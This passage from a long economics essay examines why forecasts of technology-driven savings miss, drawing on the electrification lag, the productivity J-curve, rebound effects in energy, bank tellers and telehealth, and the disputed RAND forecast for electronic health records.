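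Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel offered a simpler explanation in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). Computers made up only about 2% of the business capital stock, so even an excellent return on them could add little to national growth. The same arithmetic limits the savings from automating one small task in a clinic.

### The electric factory

The economic historian Paul David made the best-known argument for a lag in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Electricity had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, about forty years after the first stations opened. By then, motors supplied more than half of factories' mechanical power.

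The delay had a lot to do with buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the shafts, and the buildings had to be strong enough to hold the equipment. The whole system of shafts had to turn even if only one machine was needed.

Many owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine and left the shafts where they were. This saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one section for repairs while the rest carried on. But an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to tear it down, so the new designs spread first in growing industries that were building new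 plants. David estimated that the growth of electric motor capacity accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s.

The comparison with electricity shows that a valuable technology can leave the statistics almost unchanged for decades, but not that computers or anything else will follow the same path. David warned against taking it too literally. Many technologies that disappoint for twenty years continue to disappoint, and historians chose this single case knowing that electricity had succeeded.

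### The surge after 1995 and its end

Five years after David's article, productivity began to grow much faster. In *Raising the Speed Limit* (2000), Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh found that output per hour grew about 1.4% a year in 1990–95 and 2.4% a year in 1995–98. Oliner and Sichel, who had earlier explained why the effect of computers was small, also found an acceleration of roughly one percentage point in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), and they attributed about two-thirds of it to information technology. Part of technology's contribution came from businesses using more computers, and part came from rapid progress by computer and chip makers.

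In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), Robert Gordon argued that the acceleration in productivity was only the usual effect of a boom, except in the manufacture of durable goods, which includes computers. But productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession, when the effect of a boom should have faded. Triplett and Bosworth also found large gains in services, as the previous section described.

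Basker and Simcoe, in *How barcode changed retailing*, note that economists often treated retailing as "Exhibit A" for growth driven by information technology, although there was little evidence from large samples of stores. The gains may have arrived much as they did in electric factories. Basker cites research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan that found nearly all productivity growth in retailing in the 1990s came from new stores opening and old ones closing, rather than from existing stores improving.

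Economists then tried to predict whether the faster growth would last. In 2002 Oliner and Sichel projected that output per hour would grow by 2% to 2.75% a year. Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Stiroh, in *Will the U.S. Productivity Resurgence Continue?* (2004), projected 2.6% a year for the next decade.

Productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015, according to Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). At the forecast rate of 2.6% a year, output per hour would have risen by 29% in a decade, compared with 14% at 1.3%. The forecast and Syverson's figures cover slightly different parts of the economy, but the forecast was about twice the outcome. Forecasts for the same technology were therefore too pessimistic in the early 1990s and too optimistic ten years later.

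John Fernald's *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession* (2014) found that the slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008, mainly in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. Fernald saw it as a return to normal after an exceptional decade. That makes sense if much of the surge came from reorganising shops, warehouses and offices. A one-time reorganisation raises a firm's productivity quickly only while the change is under way, but the forecasters had assumed that the fast growth would be permanent.

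### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson turned the argument about lags into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). The model starts from **complementary investment**, which is spending on skills, processes and organisation. A technology yields little without this spending, but national statistics leave most of it out of investment, which distorts measured productivity in two stages.

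When a firm installs a new system, some of its staff stop producing goods and start redesigning jobs, training colleagues and cleaning up data. This work has lasting value, but statisticians don't count it. They record the same number of workers producing fewer goods, so measured productivity falls. Later the redesigned work begins to raise output. Statisticians count the extra goods but not the know-how that helped to produce them, so measured productivity rises by more than it should. Plotted over time, the fall and later rise look like a letter J.

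The error in any year can be written approximately as:

- Measured growth − true growth = (*k* × growth of the stock of know-how) − (*i* × growth of new investment in know-how)

Here *k* is the share of income earned by know-how and *i* is the share of output used to create it. Early on, the second term is larger because investment is rising fast and the stock of know-how has earned little. The first term becomes larger once investment levels off and the stock earns its return.

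In this invented example, a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth $100,000 a year. Some of them spend three years redesigning the firm's work around a new computer system. The know-how they create is worth what their time cost, and from the following year it raises the firm's annual output by 20% of that value. For simplicity, the computers are free.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Know-how at start of year | Goods sold | Goods sold plus new know-how | Goods sold if the redesign fails |
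|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | $10.0m | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| 1 | 5 | $0 | $9.5m | $10.0m | $9.5m |
| 2 | 10 | $0.5m | $9.1m | $10.1m | $9.0m |
| 3 | 5 | $1.5m | $9.8m | $10.3m | $9.5m |
| 4 | 0 | $2.0m | $10.4m | $10.4m | $10.0m |

Measured output per worker falls by 9% in two years, then rises to end 4% above where it started. It falls because the firm gives up $1.6 million of sales to build an asset, not because the firm becomes less efficient. The asset then brings in an extra $0.4 million a year, so the firm recovers the lost sales by the end of year 7.

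Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate how much know-how American firms had built around computers. With that know-how included, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. The estimate depends heavily on share prices, which can also be high because investors are too hopeful or because a firm faces little competition.

### Telling delay from failure

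The obvious objection to the J-curve is that people can use it to defend any forecast. They can take a rise in productivity as evidence that the technology works, and a fall as evidence that firms are investing in know-how. With a forty-year lag, as for electricity, nobody could call a forecast wrong for decades. In the last column of the table, the succeeding firm sells $9.1 million of goods after two years and the failing firm sells $9.0 million, so no statistician could tell from sales alone which firm was succeeding.

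A forecaster who says savings are only delayed should be able to name what is missing and show that users who already have it are doing better. Barcodes passed this test early. Scanners needed products with barcodes, and manufacturers put them on packaged goods first. Basker found that a scanner raised productivity by only 1.4% in a store that earned half its revenue from packaged groceries, but by 5.7% in one that earned 70% from them. A grocer who had seen those figures in 1982 would have had good reason to expect larger savings as barcodes spread, even though scanners were still losing money. Similarly, the hospitals that later saved money with electronic records were those with skilled IT workers nearby.

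If gains are only delayed, they should also grow with experience. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed 527 large firms and found that the benefits of computers were up to five times larger when measured over five to seven years than over one. If firms that adopted a technology long ago, and paid for the training and redesign, are doing no better than newcomers, the technology has probably failed to produce the gains. A J-curve also requires hidden investment, which should show up in training budgets and staff hours spent on redesign.

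On these tests, the record of business computers is mixed. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, covers American manufacturing. Outside the computer industry, it found little sign that industries that used information technology heavily had pulled ahead in productivity by the late 2000s. Where their output per worker did grow faster, it was because employment fell faster than output did. Those industries had been buying computers for decades, so it is hard to argue that they only needed more time.

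Even when savings do arrive, delay makes them worth less. At an interest rate of 5%, a dollar saved in twenty years is worth 38 cents today. Many of the supermarkets that bought the first scanners would have done better to wait for the next model, even though they were right that barcodes would transform their business.

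## Lower cost, more use: cash machines, home insulation and video visits

A technology can cut the cost of a service as forecast and still save no money, because people buy more of the service once it is cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons made a similar argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). Some writers feared that Britain would run short of coal, and others answered that better engines and furnaces would make the supply last. Jevons called that answer "wholly a confusion of ideas".

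If an ironmaster learns to smelt iron with less coal, profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more. Jevons argued that the new furnaces would eventually burn more coal than the old ones had saved. Scottish ironmakers had cut their coal use per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal consumption had then grown tenfold.

Those two figures imply that Scottish iron output grew more than thirtyfold. Fuel-saving furnaces can hardly explain all of that growth, since railways and foreign customers were also buying far more iron. Jevons didn't estimate how much coal Scotland would have burned with the old furnaces. He made an exception for household fires, which used about a third of Britain's coal. He expected most of any coal families saved at home to be left for later generations.

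### When a lower price means lower spending

Whether extra use cancels a saving depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.3, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 0.3%. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, and *A* is a constant, then:

- Use = *A* × price^(−*e*)
- Spending = price × use = *A* × price^(1 − *e*)
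- New spending / old spending = (new price / old price)^(1 − *e*)

If a technology cuts the price of a service by 40%, a forecaster who assumes that use will stay the same will expect spending to fall by 40% too.

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in spending | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −40% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +17% | −30% | 25% |
| 1 | +67% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.3 | +94% | +17% | 141% |

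Spending falls only if the elasticity is below 1. Above that, the price cut raises spending, and a larger cut raises it further.

Energy economists call the last column the rebound effect. *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (Stern, 2020) defines it as 1 minus the ratio of actual to potential savings. The table also applies to fuel. If insulation lets a house stay warm on 40% less gas, warmth becomes 40% cheaper, and gas use changes by the percentages in the spending column. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) explains that the rebound is about equal to the elasticity for small improvements. For large improvements, it is somewhat lower when the elasticity is below 1, which is why the table shows 25% instead of 30%.

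The price in these formulas is the one the user pays. If a hospital cuts its costs and keeps the savings, patients have no new reason to visit. People also respond when a service takes less time and effort, even if its price stays the same.

### The energy rebound debate

After the oil crises of the 1970s, governments and environmental groups promoted efficiency as a nearly free way to save energy. Amory Lovins, its best-known advocate, called it "a lunch you get paid to eat". In the 1980s the economists Khazzoom and Brookes revived Jevons's objection. Saunders (1992) then showed in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth* that, in standard growth theory, efficiency gains can increase total energy use, an outcome known as backfire. The result depends mainly on how easily firms can use energy in place of labour, machines and materials.

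Efficiency advocates were not persuaded. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that favours Saunders, reports that in 2000 the energy economist Lee Schipper compared rebound to the Loch Ness monster. In 2007 the UK Energy Research Centre reviewed the strongest version of the claim, that every cost-effective efficiency improvement raises energy use, and concluded that the evidence for it did not exist.

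Later estimates vary with how much of the economy they cover. Gillingham and colleagues selected the most reliable studies of driving and household electricity in rich countries, and most of these implied that greater use of the improved product cancels 5–25% of the expected saving. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that also counted effects on other prices, other industries and growth, and concluded that the total loss, known as rebound, may exceed half of the expected savings. Stern describes two recent studies that put rebound at around 100%, but says they need confirmation.

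The household estimates are more trustworthy because they are based on what people did when prices changed. Many of the economy-wide figures come from simulations, whose results depend on how easily the modeller assumes firms can switch between inputs. Still, it makes sense that rebound would be larger in industry, because a family with a warm house has little use for more heat, while a steelmaker with lower costs can undercut its rivals and expand. Jevons made much the same distinction between homes and factories. Saunders later estimated that rebound had offset about 60% of American producers' energy savings between 1960 and 2005, and had exceeded the savings in six sectors, including metals and mining.

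### Cash machines and bank tellers

Jevons thought labour-saving machines worked the same way as coal-saving ones. His example was seamstresses, who he believed had often earned more after the sewing machine arrived. Bank tellers became the standard modern example.

MX, a company that sells banking software, says in its article *ATMs Didn't Reduce Tellers But Today's Tech Will* that experts in the early 1970s expected cash machines to replace up to 75% of tellers. The machines did take over much of the work, and the average urban branch in the United States went from 21 tellers to 13, a fall of 38%. But branches with fewer staff were cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. (Roughly) Daily, citing research by the economist James Bessen, reports that the additional branches made up for the fewer tellers in each, and that total teller employment rose.

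The forecast failed because cash machines saved only about half as much labour per branch as the boldest forecasters expected, and because banks then used the saving to expand.

It is less clear how much of the expansion the machines caused. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks would have needed 62% more branches to employ as many tellers, but Bessen reported that urban branches increased by a little over 40% between 1988 and 2004. On those figures, urban branches would have employed about a tenth fewer tellers in total, so the national increase must have come partly from other places or years. States and Congress were also lifting limits on where banks could open branches, and the growing economy was increasing demand for banking. Cheaper branches probably contributed to the expansion, but banks would have opened some new branches anyway.

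The growth in teller jobs did not last. The US had roughly 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s and about 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking let customers do without branches, and banks closed thousands of them. Lower costs can raise demand for a service for decades, but the extra demand can disappear once customers have a substitute.

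### Home insulation in Michigan

When an efficiency programme saves less than forecast, rebound is an obvious possible explanation. The best test of this comes from the US Weatherization Assistance Program, which has insulated and repaired the homes of more than 7 million low-income households since 1976. The work is free to the household. Before work begins, an auditor enters details of the house into a computer model, which estimates how much each improvement would save. The programme pays only for energy improvements whose estimated savings are at least equal to their cost.

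Families who apply for the programme may differ from those who don't, so comparing their energy bills could mislead. Researchers also could not deny eligible families the help. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) therefore randomly picked a quarter of about 30,000 Michigan households that seemed eligible and encouraged them to apply. Their field staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, helped people with the paperwork, and sometimes drove them to the programme's offices.

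Even so, only about 6% of the encouraged households had the work done, compared with about 1% of the others. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each additional home that took part, although the improvements were free to the household and worth about $5,000. Because the two groups were otherwise alike, the researchers could still estimate the effect of the work by dividing the difference in the groups' average energy use by the 5-percentage-point difference in participation. For example, if the encouraged group used 1% less energy overall, the additional insulated homes must have used about 20% less on average.

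That was roughly what they found.

| Per household | Projected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Energy saved per year (million British thermal units) | 56 | 17 |
| Money saved per year | $653 | about $233 |
| Annual return on the investment over 16 years | about 12% | −2.3% |

The realization ratio was 0.30 for energy and 0.36 for money. The improvements cost an average of $4,585 per home, and the researchers' central estimate of the lifetime savings was about $2,350. The savings were at most 76% of the cost under every combination of interest rate and lifespan they tried. They also estimated a return to society of −7.8% a year, counting the benefit of lower emissions but valuing the energy at its wholesale cost.

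To test for rebound, surveyors visited homes on cold days in early 2013, at least a year after the insulation work was finished. They read the thermostat in 899 homes and measured the air temperature in 688. The insulated homes were 0.65°F warmer on average, but this difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers excluded extreme readings. Thermostats in the insulated homes were set about 0.6°F lower than in the others.

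Even if the extra warmth was real, it explains almost none of the missing savings, which came to about $420 a year. Heating an insulated home by one more degree Fahrenheit cost about $1.67 a month, so an extra 0.65 degrees over a six-month winter cost about $6.50. Families would have had to keep their homes about 40°F warmer than before to account for all the missing savings.

The shortfall more likely came from the computer model. It overestimated how much gas the homes were burning before the work by more than 25%, and so overestimated how much they could save. It also predicted that gas use would fall by 46%, far more than the measured 20% fall in total energy use. Fowlie and colleagues found no sign that the programme had overpaid for the work or that less experienced contractors had done worse, although their measure of experience was crude. They added that the industry rarely checked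 results afterwards and that contracts included no penalty for missing the forecast.

NASCSP, an association for the state agencies that run the programme, called an early version of the study "seriously flawed" and said it did not give a balanced account of the benefits. The most valuable of these would be better health. The Department of Energy had valued the deaths avoided at almost $5,000 per home, but Fowlie and colleagues found that it had based this figure on a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot. A fairer criticism is that the trial covered one state, during a rushed expansion of the programme after the 2008 recession.

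A second study makes it seem less likely that the Michigan result was a fluke. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 9,800 homes that the programme had treated in Illinois and found that the average home achieved 51% of the projected savings. Errors in the model, especially about wall insulation, could explain up to 41% of the shortfall, uneven workmanship up to 43%, and rebound at most 6%. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it found a much better average than Michigan's, but both studies found that rebound was a minor cause. About 42% of the Illinois homes saved more than their improvements cost, so the programme could have done better by choosing homes more carefully.

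### Video visits to the doctor

Video visits mainly led people to use more care. By the early 2010s, American companies such as Teladoc were selling phone and video consultations at any hour and promising employers and insurers that these would replace more expensive visits. MeriTalk's *New RAND Study Finds Telehealth Unlikely to Decrease Health Spending* puts the cost of each consultation at about half that of an office visit and 5% of that of an emergency visit.

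Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, used insurance claims from more than 300,000 patients in 2011–13 to study care for coughs, sore throats and other acute respiratory illnesses. They estimated that 12% of remote visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88% were new. Annual spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per user. An episode of illness cost less when the patient used remote visits, as the forecast had assumed, but there were more episodes to pay for.

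The savings from video visits depend heavily on what kind of visit they replace. Suppose a video visit costs $50, an office visit $100 and an emergency visit $1,000, in line with the ratios above. A hundred video visits cost $5,000. If 12 of them replace office visits, the insurer saves $1,200 and ends up $3,800 worse off. The insurer would break even if 50 of the 100 replaced office visits, or if only five replaced emergency visits. A video service aimed at people who are about to leave for the emergency department could therefore save money even if most of its calls didn't replace another visit.

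A video visit saves patients time as well as money, and a fair comparison should count that time. HealthExec's *Increased utilization of telehealth may put cost savings on hold* quotes the study's finding that telehealth users still cost more after the researchers included the time patients spend travelling to and attending appointments. The study compared users with non-users, so some of the difference might reflect the kind of person who signs up. It also covered only minor illnesses, which often clear up without a doctor and probably produce the most extra demand.

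When the pandemic began in 2020, Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, started paying widely for video visits, and patients used them to see their own doctors. In *The Impact of Telemedicine on Medicare Utilization, Spending, and Quality, 2019–22* (2024), Nakamoto, Cutler and colleagues compared patients of health systems that had adopted telemedicine heavily with patients of those that had adopted it least. In 2021–22 the first group had about 2% more total outpatient visits than otherwise expected and about 3% fewer emergency visits. Their care cost $248 (1.6%) more per person a year.

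Extra use therefore seems to have been much smaller when patients saw their usual doctors, although spending still didn't fall. Medicare also generally paid doctors as much for a video visit as for an in-person one during those years, so it saved little when a visit moved online, even though the patient avoided a trip. Heavy adopters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and the 1.6% increase is small enough that such differences could explain it.

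### Extra use or an overstated effect

A budget alone can't show which of these problems a technology has. In the invented example below, a forecaster expects new software to cut the cost of a clinic visit from $100 to $60. Spending falls by only half as much as forecast, for one of two reasons.

| | Before | Forecast | Result if patients come more often | Result if the software disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
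| Cost per visit | $100 | $60 | $60 | $80 |
| Visits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| Total spending | $100,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

To separate the two, an evaluator has to count visits as well as dollars:

- Spending above forecast = (actual − forecast cost per visit) × old number of visits + actual cost per visit × extra visits

The first term measures the overstated effect and the second measures the extra use. The number of visits also needs a counterfactual, because patients might have come more often anyway.

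Researchers have often skipped this step. Fowlie and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment with home insulation assumed the engineers' estimates were correct, and so attributed the missing savings to rebound. In Michigan, the same assumption would have led researchers to conclude that families had turned up the heat, when the engineers' model was actually at fault.

Sometimes the efficient product differs from the old one in other ways. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7% when households replaced a refrigerator, and it rose when they replaced an air conditioner. The new refrigerators may have been larger and the new air conditioners quieter, so these improvements probably account for some of the extra electricity use.

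The distinction matters because the clinic's patients receive 333 more visits in one case and none in the other. If patients pay for the visits themselves, each extra visit must be worth at least $60 to them, or they wouldn't buy it. It must also be worth less than $100, or they would have bought it before. The extra visits are then worth between about $20,000 and $33,000 to patients, who pay about $20,000 for them. Patients are better off even though the forecast saving has halved. Extra use leaves society worse off only if it harms other people by more than that gain, for example through pollution from a power station.

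This reasoning is weaker when an insurer pays. A patient who pays $10 for a $60 visit may book one worth only $15 to them. The same doubt applies to extra tests ordered through electronic records and extra care recommended by AI tools. Some of the new visits will still be valuable. Harvard Medical School notes that remote care may be critically important in rural areas with few specialists. Scott Ashwood told Healthcare Dive that a convenient alternative could be good for access but "probably will not save you money" unless insurers also guide patients on when to use it.

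## The forecasts for electronic billing and medical records, 1991 to 2009

Insurers and public programmes pay most American medical bills, and in 1991 they still received a large share on paper. That year the US health secretary, Louis Sullivan, asked industry leaders to plan a move to electronic billing. They formed the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, which forecast in 1993 that handling bills, payments and checks of patients' insurance coverage electronically would save $8.9 billion to $20.5 billion a year. It estimated that the industry would first have to spend $5.3 billion to $17.3 billion.

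The federal government expected smaller savings. In August 2000, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that set common formats for these transactions, and forecast net savings of $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. That is a third of the lowest figure in the industry's range, though the industry had not subtracted costs.

Nearly all bills did become electronic. CAQH, a non-profit founded by health insurers, surveys insurers and providers every year. It reported in its 2024 index that about 98% of medical claims were electronic, but only about a third of doctors' requests for an insurer's approval before treatment were fully electronic. CAQH estimated that automating the remaining manual work would save around $20 billion a year.

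After three decades of automation, CAQH's estimate of the potential savings that remained was about as large in dollars as the most optimistic forecast of 1993. Inflation and a growing number of transactions explain part of this. CAQH multiplied the number of manual transactions by the time and money that automating each one would save, so its estimate doesn't show whether offices that automated their billing spent less. The forecast savings remain unconfirmed, even though adoption became nearly complete.

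### RAND's forecast for medical records

Forecasters expected far more from electronic health records (EHRs), digital patient records that usually include tools for ordering drugs and tests. Older sources call them electronic medical records. In the most influential forecast, *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND (2005) estimated how much the United States could save if 90% of hospitals and doctors used EHRs. At the time, 20–25% of hospitals and 15–20% of doctors' offices had bought an EHR system.

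The researchers put efficiency savings at $77 billion a year once adoption reached 90%, which they expected to take 15 years. Savings would average $42 billion a year over that period. Preventing harmful drug errors would save about $4.5 billion more a year. Hospitals would spend an average of $6.5 billion a year on the systems, and doctors would spend $1.1 billion, for a total of nearly $8 billion a year.

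Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox sponsored the work. Cerner and General Electric sold medical record systems. An independent steering committee guided the project, and the researchers published their data and models, so critics could check how they reached their numbers.

Hillestad and colleagues first estimated what health care would save if information technology brought it productivity gains like those in other industries. Matching retailers' gains of about 1.5% a year would lower national health spending by an average of $346 billion a year, and matching half of the telecommunications industry's gains would save $813 billion. These figures made $77 billion look cautious, but the researchers didn't expect either result, because health care lacked the strong competition and integrated systems that had helped those industries.

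### How the simulation worked

Bigelow, Fonkych and Girosi (2005), in *Technical Executive Summary in Support of "Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Healthcare?"*, give the formula that RAND used for each type of saving:

- Savings in year *t* = *s* × *B* × *N* × (*p*ₜ − *p*₂₀₀₄)

Here *B* is what one provider spends on a task each year, *s* is the share of that spending the system saves, *N* is the number of providers, and *p* is the share of them that have adopted the system. In RAND's example, a doctor spends $7,000 a year to have dictated notes typed, and an EHR halves the cost. If there were 500,000 such doctors and adoption had risen from 15% to 50%, the saving would be $3,500 × 500,000 × 0.35, or about $610 million a year.

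The team did this for ten types of saving, five in hospitals and five in doctors' offices. It modeled adoption on a curve from other industries that had taken up complex technology. Savings began only after a provider had finished installing the system, which the team assumed would take two years in a doctor's office and four in a hospital. Estimates of *s* varied between studies, so the team ran the model with values drawn at random from the range of findings and reported the average result.

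The table combines some of the ten types.

| Source of saving | Yearly saving at 90% adoption | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | $34.7bn | 45% |
| Nurses' administrative time | $13.7bn | 18% |
| Drugs prescribed outside hospital | $11.8bn | 15% |
| Laboratory tests | $4.8bn | 6% |
| Keeping and fetching paper records | $3.9bn | 5% |
| Drugs used in hospital | $3.5bn | 5% |
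| Scans and X-rays outside hospital | $3.3bn | 4% |
| Typing up dictated notes | $1.7bn | 2% |
| **Total** | **$77.4bn** | **100%** |

McKinsey had based its barcode forecast on savings that a grocer could check with a stopwatch. By contrast, paper records and typing, which an EHR replaces most directly, made up only 7% of the savings in RAND's forecast. Most of the rest depended on hospitals discharging patients sooner, nurses putting their freed time to use, and doctors prescribing differently.

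### The evidence behind the largest items

The estimate for hospital stays came from three hospitals. Stays had become 5.1% shorter at Ohio State University's hospitals, 10.5% shorter at Wishard Memorial Hospital and, according to an article in a medical computing magazine, 30% shorter at Maimonides Medical Center. The average is about 15%, or about 8% without Maimonides. Using the lower average would cut the saving from shorter stays roughly in half, so around $17 billion of the $77 billion depended on the magazine's figure for Maimonides.

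The evidence on nurses' time was no stronger. It consisted of a study of a ten-bed intensive care unit, a second-hand report from Norway, and the opinion of industry experts. For typing costs, the team had 11 findings, with savings ranging from 20% to 100%. Four came from vendors' websites, and three of those reported a 100% saving.

Most of the studies compared a hospital or practice before and after it installed a system, without a comparison group, so they would have credited the computers with the effects of any other change during those years, such as pressure from insurers to discharge patients sooner. RAND's list of its main evidence includes only three randomised trials, all at Wishard. They found savings of 10–15% on stays, drugs and tests, but Wishard was one large public hospital and may not have been typical.

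RAND left studies that found no saving, or found harm, out of its estimate. Hillestad and colleagues treated these results as "likely being attributable to ineffective or not-yet-effective implementation". Bigelow and colleagues explained that their data came from "the literature on successes", and that it seemed "unduly pessimistic to assume that failures are forever".

In this invented example, ten hospitals install the same system. Five cut their costs by 10%, three see no change, and two see their costs rise by 5%. The average saving is 10% among the five that cut costs and 4% among all ten. A forecaster who uses the 10% figure assumes that the other five hospitals will eventually do as well.

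That sometimes happens. Early barcode scanners lost money in many stores, and later ones paid off. But the five successful hospitals may have been lucky or had unusually good managers, in which case 10% is too high even for a hospital that installs the system properly. Like the J-curve, RAND's rule could also be used to excuse any disappointing result.

Hillestad and colleagues presented the $77 billion as a technical potential, and wrote that their estimates were "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". They added that the evidence was too weak for strong predictions, and that providers might use the gains to improve care instead of cutting costs.

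The RAND researchers still thought the estimate was robust enough to act on. Girosi and colleagues, who wrote RAND's detailed report on costs and savings, found that projected savings were five times the costs, so the country would come out ahead even if much of the savings never arrived. With average savings of $42 billion and costs of just under $8 billion, it would break even if it realized about 18 percent of those savings. This is a good argument for the technology if the costs are right and the savings are real, but it gives much less support to a budget that already counts on the $77 billion.

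### From $77 billion to $162 billion

RAND's summary for policymakers was bolder than its technical reports. *Health Information Technology* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) listed among its key findings that the technology "would save money" if properly implemented and widely adopted, and that efficiency savings alone could be $77 billion a year "or more". One heading read "The Government Should Act Now".

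On the day RAND published that summary, the Commonwealth Fund (2005), a health research foundation, wrote that connected systems "would slice $162 billion a year from the nation's health care bill". RAND's researchers had estimated just over $81 billion in efficiency and safety savings, and had written that better prevention and care of chronic disease could eventually double that amount. The foundation presented the doubled figure as a definite yearly saving.

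The doubling of savings was the weakest part of the forecast. RAND's model produced savings of $147 billion a year if every eligible patient joined a disease management programme and everyone adopted a healthy lifestyle. But patients take their medicines as prescribed only about half the time and follow lifestyle advice about a tenth of the time. With participation closer to those rates, RAND's estimate fell to about $40 billion, half of what doubling would require. Bigelow and colleagues also found "little or no guidance" on how to design a computer system that gets people to change how they live.

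Three years later, Hillestad no longer claimed these savings. In *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology* (Hillestad, 2008), testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, he said the team had not estimated savings from healthier patients, because preventing one disease can raise spending if people live longer and develop others.

### The dispute of 2008

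By then members of Congress were drafting laws to promote EHRs, and the Congressional Budget Office had to estimate what those laws would cost. In May 2008 Hagen and Richmond concluded that RAND's figure was not an appropriate guide. They had three main objections:

- **Potential and likely effects.** RAND's estimate of the potential assumed "appropriate changes in health care", which might not happen.
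- **Selected studies.** RAND used only studies with favourable results, although peer-reviewed journals had published others that found no benefit. Hagen and Richmond thought that this "clearly biases" an estimate of the actual effect.
- **The counterfactual.** RAND measured savings from the 2004 level of adoption, which was likely to rise anyway.

They also doubted RAND's largest item, the savings from shorter hospital stays. RAND had assumed that cutting a stay by 10% would cut its cost by about 10%. But an EHR mainly shortens stays by speeding up tests and procedures, which the hospital still has to carry out. Suppose a five-day stay costs $10,000, of which $6,000 pays for an operation, drugs and tests, and $4,000 pays for five days of bed and nursing. Sending the patient home a day early saves $800 in bed and nursing costs, while RAND's assumption implies a saving of about $2,000.

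The estimate for drugs had a similar weakness. One of its three sources was an expert panel's opinion about doctors who receive a fixed sum per patient and so gain by prescribing cheaper drugs. RAND applied the results to all doctors, including the majority who had no such incentive.

The other well-known forecast, from the Center for Information Technology Leadership, also put savings at about $80 billion a year. Hagen and Richmond pointed out that the two groups had measured different things. RAND counted savings inside hospitals and practices, while the Center counted only savings from exchanging records between them, using a health system without even fax machines as its baseline. The two totals therefore matched by coincidence, and neither forecast confirmed the other.

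Hagen and Richmond were wrong to describe both totals as net savings, because RAND's $77 billion is gross. Hillestad estimated that net savings would average about $34 billion a year over the 15 years.

Hillestad and Robert Brook, the head of RAND's health unit, replied for RAND in a letter to the budget office's director, Peter Orszag, according to Nextgov's *Feud erupts over forecasts of health IT's long-term costs*. They complained that the office had offered no other way to measure the savings. In *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs and Benefits*, RAND argued that its estimate was probably too low, because it left out billing, medical research and most improvements in health. It denied that its study was "static", saying that its model had adoption rising over 15 years. It accepted that it had left out "a few cases of negative effects", mostly errors, and assumed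 that the systems that caused them "will not proliferate".

That last answer addressed harmful systems but not the studies that had found no savings, which were the larger part of the complaint. RAND had a fair point about the omitted benefits, though a forecast can leave out some savings and still overstate the ones it includes. Orszag replied in CBO's *The RAND health IT study redux* that getting the omitted benefits would take much more than adoption. To save money through research on treatments, for example, someone would have to build the databases, run the studies and persuade doctors to act on the results.

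RAND's formula allows for rising adoption of EHRs, but the researchers always subtract the 2004 level. That comparison is right for estimating what EHRs are worth, but a legislator deciding whether to subsidise them needs a comparison with the adoption that would have happened without the subsidy.

### What a subsidy can take credit for

In this invented example, each percentage point of adoption saves the country $1 billion a year. Without any new law, adoption would rise from 20% to 90% over 20 years. A subsidy makes the same purchases happen sooner.

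| Year | Adoption without subsidy | Adoption with subsidy | Yearly savings compared with year 0 | Yearly savings due to the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | 35% | 60% | $40bn | $25bn |
| 10 | 55% | 85% | $65bn | $30bn |
| 15 | 75% | 90% | $70bn | $15bn |
| 20 | 90% | 90% | $70bn | $0 |

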